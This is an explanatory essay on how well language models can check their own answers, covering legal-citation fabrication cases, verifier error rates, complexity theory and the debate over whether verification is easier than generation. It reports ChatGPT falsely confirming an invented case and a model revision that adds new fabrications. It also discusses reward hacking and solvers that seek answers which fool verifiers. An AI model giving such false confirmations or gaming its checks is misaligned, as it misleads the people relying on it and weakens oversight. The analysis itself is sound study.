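# Self-critique and verifier quality: when checking an answer takes as much knowledge as solving it, and what external verifiers add

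## What it means for a model to check its own answer

In self-critique, an AI model reviews its own answer without new information from outside. These models are mostly large language models (LLMs), which generate text piece by piece and write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Self-critique is popular because a second request to the same model requires no expert or database, and because checking a finished answer seems like it should be easier than producing one.

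ChatGPT failed to catch its own fabrication in a New York court case. In early 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz needed to show that his client, hurt by a serving cart on an Avianca flight, had not sued the airline too late. He asked ChatGPT for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and it produced several, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which does not exist. According to Judge Castel's 2023 order sanctioning the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz at some point asked "Is Varghese a real case", and ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. When he asked for the source, The Jerusalem Post reported, ChatGPT apologized for the earlier confusion and continued "Upon double-checking". As far as the record shows, it double-checked using only the same model that had invented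 the case.

A different sort of check settled the matter. The court searched for the decision and could not find it, and the clerk of the appeals court named in the citation confirmed that no party called Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. Schwartz had run a similar check himself by entering the citation on a lookup site. He found nothing, but told the court he had assumed that ChatGPT could not make cases up.

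The solver is the model or person that produces an answer; many papers call it the "generator". The verifier is the model, person or program that judges whether the answer is right. In self-critique, one model does both jobs, as ChatGPT did here. An external verifier draws on something outside the solver, such as the clerk's filing system, the result of running a program, a source text or another model.

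### Judging, locating, repairing

Schwartz asked only for a verdict. A request to "review your answer" usually requires the model to judge whether the answer is right, locate any error, and repair it. The model can do any one of these well and the next one badly.

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a Louisiana case decided in May 2026, a person judged a draft and located its errors, leaving the model only to repair them. A lawyer had drafted a brief with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. According to the judge's order, excerpted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a human law clerk read the draft and found invented quotations. The lawyer passed the errors to Claude to fix, but the revision contained new fabrications. He filed it unread, and the judge found seven quotations that were either absent from the decisions cited or misrepresented, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking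 down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

A model can also fail at the first job, judging the answer, when the answer is right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a dialogue in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 is asked how much a man spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and four cost $5. The model correctly answered $75. The next prompt told it to review the answer and find problems. The model reported a problem and recalculated the daily cost, correctly, as $2.50, but then multiplied it by 15, the number of four-packs, instead of by the number of days, and arrived at $37.50. The prompt had skipped the judging step by assuming there was a problem to find. Since no repair can improve a right answer, the outcome in such cases depends entirely on whether the model judges the answer correctly.

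Papers in this area do not always separate judging whether an answer is right from locating the error. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, describes self-correction as an initial response, then feedback, then refinement. Feedback includes both the verdict and the location of the error, and they see it as the bottleneck. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a paper mainly about locating errors, compared three ways of having a model verify its own work, from lenient to strict. Strictness changed which mistakes the model made, but under all three, the model went on to change a larger share of its right answers to wrong ones than of its wrong answers to right ones.

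### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier that answers yes or no can be wrong in two ways, and they need separate counts. Suppose a solver gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and a verifier goes through them:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 81 (true positives) | 9 (false negatives) | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 4 (false positives) | 6 (true negatives) | 10 |
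| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, here 81 of 90, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 4 of 10, or 40%. "Positive" just means that the verifier said yes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define both rates for a particular solver $S$, verifier $V$ and set of problems $\mathcal{D}$. Written as probabilities, they are

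$$\text{true positive rate} = \Pr(V \text{ accepts } y \mid y \text{ is right}), \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \Pr(V \text{ accepts } y \mid y \text{ is wrong}),$$

where $y$ is an answer that $S$ gives to a problem drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. One consequence is easy to miss. Both rates depend on the solver $S$ and the set of problems $\mathcal{D}$ as well as on the verifier $V$, so a verifier has no false positive rate of its own that it carries from task to task. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives an example: a model that leaned heavily towards endorsing its own answers lost that lean when the researchers showed it plainly wrong answers that it had not produced.

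Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, doesn't show most of this. The verifier in the table gives 81 + 6 = 87 correct verdicts out of 100. A verifier that accepts everything scores higher, with 90, because 90 of the answers are right. Among the accepted answers, however, the share that are right stays at the solver's 90% with the verifier that accepts everything, but rises to 81 out of 85, a little over 95%, with the verifier in the table.

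One remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The mix of right and wrong answers then no longer affects the score. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare verifiers of medical image questions. The verifier in the table gets (90% + 60%) / 2 = 75%. A verifier that accepts every answer gets 50%, as does one that rejects every answer.

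Verifiers err in both directions, but more often by accepting wrong answers. In Jin and colleagues' tests, six models asked to check their own answers accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers in AI training, cites an LLM verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. It also cites a scoring model with the opposite tendency, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Which is better depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Someone who can easily get more answers from the solver may not mind losing good ones, whereas in the yogurt dialogue all the harm came from a false rejection.

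A verifier is sound if its false positive rate is exactly zero, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer, though it may reject right ones. A verifier that rejects everything is also sound, so soundness alone is not worth much. Huang and colleagues describe running a program against unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what code does, as a "perfect verifier" for programming problems, provided the problem clearly specifies the behaviour wanted. Tests that cover only part of that behaviour will pass some wrong programs.

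### The generation-verification gap

Rates describe the verifier. A developer usually wants to know something else, namely how much better the answers get. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap for a solver $f$ and a verifier $g$ as

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f).$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average quality of the solver's answers, which is its accuracy if a right answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0. The verifier gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and $w$ turns that score into a weight. We get $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ by multiplying the probability of each answer by its weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. In the simplest version, the weight is 1 for answers that score above some threshold and 0 for the rest, which discards the answers the verifier rejects.

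Their worked example is a wage problem. Weng earns $12 an hour babysitting and worked 50 minutes, so she earned $10. The solver answers five times:

| Answer | How the solver got there | Right? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.833 hours × $12 | yes | accept |
| $10 | 5/6 of an hour × $12 | yes | accept |
| $6 | takes 50 minutes for half an hour | no | reject |
| $10 | $0.20 a minute × 50 | yes | reject |
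| $8 | half an hour's pay plus a $2 bonus | no | accept |

Before filtering, three of the five answers are right, or 60%. After filtering, two of the remaining three are right, or 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. The gap is positive even though the verifier is poor. It rejected a sound calculation and accepted one that included a bonus found nowhere in the problem. Three of its five verdicts are correct, so its accuracy is 60%, the same as that of a verifier that accepts every answer. But accepting every answer changes nothing, so that verifier would have a gap of zero. A verifier that accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones would have a negative gap.

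The size of the gap depends on the solver too. A solver that is right 99% of the time leaves room for one percentage point at most, and the errors that remain are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the room that was left; in the wage example that is 6.7 points out of a possible 40, or about 17%. And if the solver gives the same answer every time, filtering cannot help at all. This matters because people also use "generation-verification gap" loosely, to mean that checking is easier than solving. The two can come apart. A problem may be trivial to check and still show no gap, because the solver never gets it wrong. (Verifier gain, which Lu and colleagues use, is a close relative: the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the solver's own.)

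### Where self-review is in use

The most familiar use of checking is to improve answers as a model gives them, either by having the model revise a draft or by sampling many answers and keeping the one a verifier prefers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions verifiers that rank whole solutions to mathematics problems, verifiers that score each step, and Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes its own checking questions before it revises.

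Models also check their own answers during training. In the procedure that Song and colleagues study, a model generates many responses, the same model verifies them, and developers then train it on the responses that pass. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, the verdict can serve as the reward. A false positive then rewards the model for a bad answer and makes similar answers more likely. Some false positives are easy to trigger. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests in which single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false positive rate of one verifier, Llama-3-70B, to 80.6%.

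The last use of self-checking is helping people oversee models, and there may be no good substitute for it here. Developers can pay experts to label answers as right or wrong, but Song and colleagues point out that this is expensive and gives little signal in fields where models outperform people. A stronger model can label the answers instead, unless the model being checked is already the strongest available. Developers then have only the model's own judgment, that of its peers, and whatever mechanical checks the subject allows. A critique can still help a person who could not have solved the problem, particularly if it locates an error precisely, because one suspicious line is easier to check than forty pages. An approval is less informative, since all six models in Jin and colleagues' study were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. These are correlated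 errors, meaning that solver and verifier tend to go wrong on the same questions in the same way, and a person who sees only the verdict cannot spot them.

### Two claims

All of these uses depend on the claim that checking is easier than solving, which is true for some problems. Finding a number $x$ with $x^3 - 2x = 21$ takes a little work, while checking $x = 3$ only requires computing 27 − 6 = 21. Jin and colleagues also use equations as an example, but argue that checking is not necessarily easier for questions about images, since a verifier may have to find the same detail in the scan that the solver missed. For the Varghese citation, the difficulty depends on what the verifier has access to. Anyone with the right volume of court reports can check it in a minute. Without that volume, the check requires knowing which cases exist, which ChatGPT didn't know when it made the case up.

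The other claim is that a model can therefore correct itself. Huang and colleagues ask why a model with that ability did not give the right answer the first time. One possible reason is that models generate text with some randomness, so an unlucky early choice can lead to a wrong answer on a problem the model is able to solve. A second look might well catch that kind of error. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They planted errors in models' written reasoning and, across a range of models and datasets, saw the models notice and recover within the same answer, including models without special training for long reasoning. But a planted error is one the model was not inclined to make. A mistake that comes from something the model does not know or has misunderstood may look just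 as plausible to it on the second reading.

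## Theory: when checking takes less work or knowledge than solving

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, has a precise version of the claim that checking is easier than solving. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) illustrates it with prime numbers. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and publishes only the product, nobody can realistically recover the primes, but anyone can check a proposed pair in a split second, and the security of the internet depends on this difference.

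### Problems with quick checks

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, if the question is whether a Sudoku has a solution, a completed grid proves the "yes".

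Every problem in P is also in NP, since a program that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need the proof. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems have quick checks but no quick solution.

Here is a four-by-four Sudoku. Every row, every column and every two-by-two corner block must contain the numbers 1 to 4 once each.

| Puzzle | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| 1 · · · | 1 2 3 4 |
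| · · · 2 | 3 4 1 2 |
| · · 4 · | 2 1 4 3 |
| · 3 · · | 4 3 2 1 |

Twelve cells are empty, so there are $4^{12}$, or about 16.8 million, ways to fill them. Checking the proposed answer takes sixteen small tests (four rows, four columns, four blocks and four clues) that require no skill at Sudoku.

Anyone who plays Sudoku can solve this one in a minute without trying millions of grids, so at this size checking is only slightly easier than solving. The difference grows with the grid, because the number of tests needed to check a solution rises only modestly, while every known general method of solving takes exponential time in the worst case. The same is true of 3SAT, in which the solver must set variables to true or false to satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 300 variables there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations, but testing one of them against 1,200 clauses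 takes at most 3,600 look-ups.

Lu and colleagues, who used Sudoku and 3SAT in their experiments, write that solving them requires exponential time. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

### What a quick check needs

The rules and clues of a Sudoku puzzle completely specify a correct answer. A verifier needs both, because a grid can follow the rules and still contradict a clue. Most work that people give to models is less well defined. For example, a company that outsources part of an app may get back a large piece of code, which should do its job and have no security holes. Tools can prove that code meets a formal specification, but writing down what the company wants in a formal language may take as much work as writing the code. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, argues more generally that human intent is underspecified by nature, so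 every verifier tests a stand-in for it.

The answer also has to contain something a verifier can test, such as a completed puzzle grid. A bare claim that the puzzle has no solution contains nothing to test, so a verifier may have to repeat the whole search to confirm it. Membership in NP guarantees a quickly checkable proof only when the answer is "yes".

Finally, the verifier has to run the tests without mistakes. Swapping the last two numbers in the top row of the proposed answer, so that the row reads 1 2 4 3, makes the third and fourth columns fail, but all the rows, blocks and clues still pass. A verifier that ran the other fourteen of the sixteen tests perfectly but skipped those two would accept a wrong answer.

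### Facts, sources and answer keys

A recalled fact contains nothing to test. Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911, for example, but 1912 looks just as plausible, and no calculation shows which is right. Other knowledge can narrow the range. Someone who knows that Curie died in 1934 can reject 1935, but that still leaves every year from her first prize to her death, and it requires the verifier to know another fact. Lu and colleagues make the same point about the science, social science and general knowledge questions in their experiments, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

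With a source, checking can again become much easier than solving. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. He writes that solving one often means browsing hundreds of websites, but a person with a proposed answer can search directly to see whether it meets the question's conditions. Checking is even easier with an answer key. Once somebody has done the hard work of producing one, checking the final answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial for everyone else. A good set of tests similarly makes code easier to check.

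How much a key helps depends on how many right answers there are. Wei gives the example "Name a Dutch soccer player", where a list of famous players would help but a verifier would often still have work to do, since an obscure player is a perfectly good answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe a task on which a key makes checking harder. The solver must draw a graph, meaning points joined by lines, in which the shortest path between two given points has a certain length. A simple program can measure that path directly. To use a key instead, someone would have to list every acceptable graph, and the verifier would have to decide whether the solver's graph had the same structure as any of them. (The paper calls this last problem NP-hard, which nobody had proved when it came out, but the example works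 without that.)

### Finding a bug and ruling one out

A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year is right about every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong about 1900. Running it on 1900 alone proves that it has a bug, and anybody with a calendar for that year can confirm it.

A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible inputs, too many to test. One failing input is enough to show that the program has a bug, but showing that it works on every input requires an argument about the code itself. If the programmer supplies that argument as a formal proof, checking becomes easy again. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a 2022 post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, points out that no method can decide in general whether a program computes a given function, but a simple procedure can check whether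 a given text is a proof that it does.

The same asymmetry explains why a critique that points to a specific error is more useful to a person than an approval. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike applies it to bugs in a large code base. Proposals for debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers, also rely on it. Another commenter on Wentworth's post asked what use it was to have an AI name a problem, fix it and ask again, if at the end nobody has reason to believe "everything is OK". The loop does remove real bugs, but it can't guarantee that none remain. When the reports stop, how confident a person should be depends on how likely the model was to find a bug if one was there.

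### When many answers are right

Chandak and colleagues compare solving and checking by imagining oracles, devices that do one job perfectly. If a question has exactly one right answer, a solving oracle can also check a proposed answer by producing its own and comparing the two. A checking oracle is less useful for solving, because a solver would have to submit candidates until the oracle accepted one, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the answer. So when there is only one right answer, solving is at least as hard as checking.

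That argument fails when many answers are right. Comparing an essay with another good essay does not show whether the first is good. Guessing, meanwhile, gets easier. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all possible answers and $\mathcal{A}_Q$ the set of right answers to question $Q$, a solver who guesses at random and consults the checking oracle each time needs

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{|\mathcal{A}_Q|}$$

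guesses on average. If one possible answer in twenty is right, that is twenty guesses. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts: a bigger board is easier to hit, but saying exactly where its edge runs may be hard.

One of their examples is the task of giving two graphs with different structures. A solver can draw one with three lines and another with four. A judge who receives two tangled graphs with the same number of lines may have a much harder job. The judge's job is hard because of these borderline cases, which a solver can avoid. Having many right answers does not always make checking hard. Half of all whole numbers are odd, for example, and the last digit is enough to check one.

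They also distinguish checking an answer from picking the right one out of a list. Someone who can check can also pick, by checking each option in turn. But someone who can pick can't necessarily check, because picking relies on knowing that one of the options is right, and a verifier given a single answer has no such guarantee.

### Checking a matrix product

Wei writes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as long as finding it. Matrix multiplication does have a shortcut for checking, which the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds discovered in the 1970s, although Lu and colleagues write that checking a matrix product "offers no such shortcut" as Sudoku and 3SAT do.

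Suppose a solver has to multiply $A$ by $B$ and hands in $C$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom right entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, so $C$ is wrong. Freivalds' check does not recompute the entries. The verifier picks a vector $r$ of random zeros and ones, works out $Br$, multiplies the result by $A$, and compares it with $Cr$. If $C$ is right, the two must agree. With two-by-two matrices there are only four possible vectors:

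| $r$ | $Br$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | agree |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | agree |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | differ |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | differ |

Two of the four expose the error, so one random trial catches it half the time. For matrices of any size, a trial misses an error with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has a nonzero entry $d$ in some column $j$. The trial misses the error only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero. The entry of $Dr$ for the row containing $d$ is $d \cdot r_j$ plus terms that don't involve $r_j$. Changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes this entry by $d$, so at most one of the two values can make it zero, and the verifier picks each with probability 1/2.

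Freivalds' check saves work by multiplying by a vector first, so it never has to multiply two matrices together. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications, while each trial of the check takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about $3n^2$ steps. For $n = 1{,}000$, that is three million steps instead of a billion. Twenty independent trials take 60 million steps, and the chance that all twenty miss an error is below one in a million.

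So the remark by Lu and colleagues is too strong, though it is close to true for small matrices. The schoolbook method needs only 8 multiplications for a two-by-two product, fewer than the 12 or so steps in one trial, and twenty trials save work only when the matrices are larger than about 60 by 60. The saving can't be exponential either, since multiplying matrices takes only polynomial time.

A verifier also has to know the shortcut and do the arithmetic correctly. In the last row of the table, the verifier must add 33 and 60. If it gets 94 instead of 93, the two sides agree and it accepts the wrong product. Slips can also make a verifier reject a right product. For two ten-by-ten matrices, one trial has about 300 small steps. A verifier that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes one trial without a slip about 74% of the time. Twenty trials have 6,000 steps, and the chance of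 no slip falls to about 0.25%. Since nearly any slip makes the two sides differ, this verifier would reject almost every right product. More trials make an error-free verifier less likely to accept a wrong product, but they make this one useless unless it recalculates each mismatch before rejecting.

### The dispute about research and engineering

Researchers also disagree about whether checking is easier than solving when the work has no formal specification. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted that people could verify AI systems' contributions to alignment research. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, thought this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, verification is much easier than generation in almost every field of research and development. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise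 an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Confirming that general relativity explains what physicists observe is easier than inventing the theory, and testing a quantum computer is easier than building one. Christiano thought the same was true of philosophy and of ideas about alignment, but acknowledged that the evidence there is less objective.

The verifiers in these examples, however, can use more than the answer itself. Christiano's software reviewer can run the program, get clear explanations from its author and ask for good tests. Christiano says that to judge a machine learning paper, a reader typically needs more data than the paper contains, for instance from independent replications. These are external verifiers, so their success is weak evidence that a model can check itself by rereading.

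In a post, Wentworth disputes the general claim that checking is easier than solving. Wentworth argues that the intuition comes from NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check. NP therefore shows only that checking is easier than solving among problems for which checking is easy, which is "rather a less impressive claim". Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops, which is trivial, even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

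Several commenters on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* thought the comparison unfair, because the solver gets to choose an easy program while the verifier has to handle any program. If someone else sets the question, a verifier who can solve it never has to do more than solve it again. Others said that the solver should have to supply a proof, and that the verifier can send back anything too hard to follow. Another commenter gave the example of semiprimes, which are numbers with exactly two prime factors. Anyone can make one by multiplying two primes, but checking that a large number is a semiprime means factoring it, which is very hard. If the solver also has to supply the two primes as proof, the check is easy.

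I find the next exchange the more important one for AI.

One commenter compared Wentworth's example to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy and judging whether a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough is hard, but a customer who receives the second can ask for a taller one. The reply was that this works only if the customer notices the problem. A solver that benefits from fooling the verifier will look for bad answers that seem fine, and the verifier has to be able to catch all of them.

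Training that rewards a model for the verifier's false positives can have the same effect even when the solver has no such interest. *The Verification Horizon* describes this as optimization widening the gap between the stand-in and the intent, for example through reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what people wanted.

The defenders of easy verification also replied that someone else can look for the flaw, so that the verifier only has to confirm it. One of them looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood showed that it was flawed. This case supports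 both sides, because mathematicians missed the flaw even though the argument was fully written out, but others could confirm it once Heawood had found it.

Another objection is that checking can require expertise. In many fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, and a verifier without expertise won't ask them. Someone who can't program can see whether a piece of code works today, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could understand or modify it.

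Part of the disagreement is about what the claim is. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that Christiano's underlying view is that verifying solutions is generally "easy", which is stronger than saying it is easier than generating them. One reply said this was inaccurate, and another objected that the post had switched to a different claim. Verification can be easier than generation and still be hard. For example, finding every flaw in a refrigerator may be hard, even if designing a better one is harder. That comparison may help someone decide whether to delegate the design, but it doesn't show that the refrigerator is safe.

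Wei makes a different claim, which he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He considers a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons meets all five conditions. Wei's made-up diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", does not, because it takes a moment to propose but years to test. Verifier's law is compatible with Wentworth's point because it doesn't specify how many tasks are easy to verify. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he also notes that it would be hard for a benchmark to become popular if its answers were hard to verify, so the record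 contains few tasks that would test the law.

### Learning to verify without learning to solve

If a model gets better at checking answers, does it have to get better at producing them? Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that it doesn't, for one kind of verifier. A reward model is a model that scores answers, usually to guide the training of another. An implicit reward model takes its score from a language model's own probabilities:

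$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Since the same probabilities determine both the model's scores and its answers, it seemed plausible that such a model could learn to score right answers highly only by learning to give them.

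This is wrong because the score in the formula depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how large it is. Suppose the model gives a right answer once in a trillion attempts before training. Training makes each right answer ten times as likely and leaves the wrong ones almost unchanged. Every right answer now scores about $\beta \ln 10$ higher than every wrong one, so the model ranks answers perfectly, but it still gives a right answer only once in a hundred billion attempts. In general, Razin and colleagues show that a model can score right answers above wrong ones by a margin $\delta$ even if its chance of producing a right answer has grown by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

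They also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. It then scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, but it produced no correct routes itself, even for the graphs it had trained on.

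This is good evidence that a single model can have one of the two abilities without the other. It applies less well to a model that reviews its own work, because the researchers supplied the labels for the training pairs, so the model learned to check from outside information. The theorem also covers only the easier task of picking the right answer from a list, since it guarantees only that right answers outscore wrong ones to the same prompt. A model that rejects bad answers one at a time also needs a cutoff score.

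### From theory to actual models

Results about P and NP describe how the work grows in the worst case for programs that follow a procedure exactly. Even though a quick check exists for a completed Sudoku, an LLM might write out all sixteen tests, write out only some of them, or give its verdict at once. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work on transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, suggesting that even shallow ones can often verify answers, while long planning is computationally harder. But even if a transformer could carry out a check, training may not have produced one that does.

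Counting computational steps also leaves out the knowledge a task requires. Recalling the year of Curie's prize and confirming it both take very little computation, but a model that has the year wrong will fail at both. The theory doesn't cover what happens when an unreliable solver checks an answer by solving the problem again. That check is perfect if the solver is perfect, but an unreliable solver may repeat its mistake and take the agreement as confirmation.

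## Theory: how much an imperfect verifier can improve answers

How much a verifier can improve a solver's answers depends on the solver's accuracy $p$, the verifier's true positive rate $t$ and its false positive rate $f$.

Suppose a solver gives 1,000 answers and 600 are right, so $p = 0.6$. A verifier with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$ accepts 540 of the right answers and 160 of the 400 wrong ones. Of the 700 answers it accepts, 540 are right, or 77%. In general, a share $pt$ of all answers is right and accepted, and a share $(1-p)f$ is wrong and accepted, so

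$$\text{accuracy of accepted answers} = \frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the same formula from Bayes' rule. Subtracting $p$ from it gives the verifier gain.

| Solver accuracy $p$ | $t$ | $f$ | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 77% | 17 points |
| 60% | 90% | 80% | 63% | 3 points |
| 60% | 90% | 0% | 100% | 40 points |
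| 10% | 90% | 40% | 20% | 10 points |

The pattern is easier to see in odds. Among accepted answers, the ratio of right to wrong is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f},$$

so the verifier matters only through $t/f$. In the top row that ratio is 2.25, which turns odds of 3 to 2 into 27 to 8. In the bottom row the same verifier turns 1 to 9 into 1 to 4, and four out of five accepted answers are still wrong. To get that weak solver's accepted answers to 90%, a verifier with $t = 0.9$ would need a false positive rate of about 1%.

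If $t = f$, the verdict is independent of whether an answer is right, so the odds don't change and the gain is zero, even if both rates are high.

### Why more attempts run into a ceiling

A developer can keep drawing answers from the solver until the verifier accepts one, which is called rejection sampling. On a single question, every draw has the same $p$, $t$ and $f$, so an answer that the verifier accepts on the tenth draw is no more likely to be right than one it accepts on the first. The formula is therefore a ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out how quickly the success rate approaches it. With $N$ draws, and counting it as a failure if the verifier accepts nothing,

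$$S_N=\frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad s=pt+(1-p)f.$$

For the verifier in the top row, this gives 54% with one draw, 70% with two, 75% with three and 77% with five. With five draws, at least one is right 99% of the time, so nearly all the failures come from the verifier accepting a wrong answer.

With one draw, the success rate is lower than the solver's 60%, because the verifier rejects some right answers and no other draws can replace them. Iyengar found the same effect with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, a filter cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

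Many verifiers give a score rather than a yes or no, and a stricter cutoff can raise the ceiling. If it lowers $t$ to 0.5 but $f$ to 0.1, accepted answers are 88% right, though getting one takes about 2.9 draws on average instead of 1.4. The ROC curve plots $t$ against $f$ for every possible cutoff. Dorner and colleagues prove that as the cutoff gets stricter, $t/f$ approaches the slope of this curve at the origin, which determines the final ceiling. (If some cutoff accepts some right answers and no wrong ones, the ceiling is 100%.) The same limit applies to best-of-N, in which the developer draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

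A developer therefore can't predict from a trial with few draws how well a verifier will do with many. Results with few draws depend on the other end of the curve, where the cutoff is lenient. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, two verifiers of different sizes gave the same accuracy with few draws but different accuracies with more.

### A verifier that solves the problem again

Suppose a verifier checks an answer by solving the problem itself and accepts only if the two answers match. It gets the right answer with probability $q$, so it accepts a right answer with probability $t = q$. When it is wrong, it gives one of $m$ possible wrong answers, each equally likely regardless of the solver's answer, so it accepts any particular wrong answer with probability $f = (1-q)/m$.

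On a multiple-choice question with four options, $m = 3$. If solver and verifier are each right 60% of the time, then $f = 0.4/3$, or about 0.13, and the accuracy of accepted answers is

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.6}{0.6\times 0.6+0.4\times 0.133}\approx 87\%.$$

A verifier can improve answers even if it is worse than the solver. The gain is positive whenever $q$ is greater than $1/(m+1)$, so here the verifier only has to do better than guessing among the four options.

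Now suppose the verifier is still right 60% of the time but repeats every mistake the solver makes. Then $f = 1$. All its errors fall on questions the solver got wrong, so it is right on all the others and $t = 1$. It accepts every answer, so the gain is zero.

Most real cases probably lie between these two. One simple way to model them is a verifier that reproduces the solver's answer on some share of questions, right or wrong, and works independently on the rest. Its own accuracy is 60% in every row:

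| Share of questions on which it reproduces the solver's answer | $t$ | $f$ | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.13 | 87% |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 68% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60% |

The verifier's knowledge is the same in all four rows, and only its independence changes. A fully independent verifier that is right 40% of the time has $t = 0.4$ and $f = 0.2$, which also gives 75%. So a little independence can make up for a large lack of knowledge, at least in this model.

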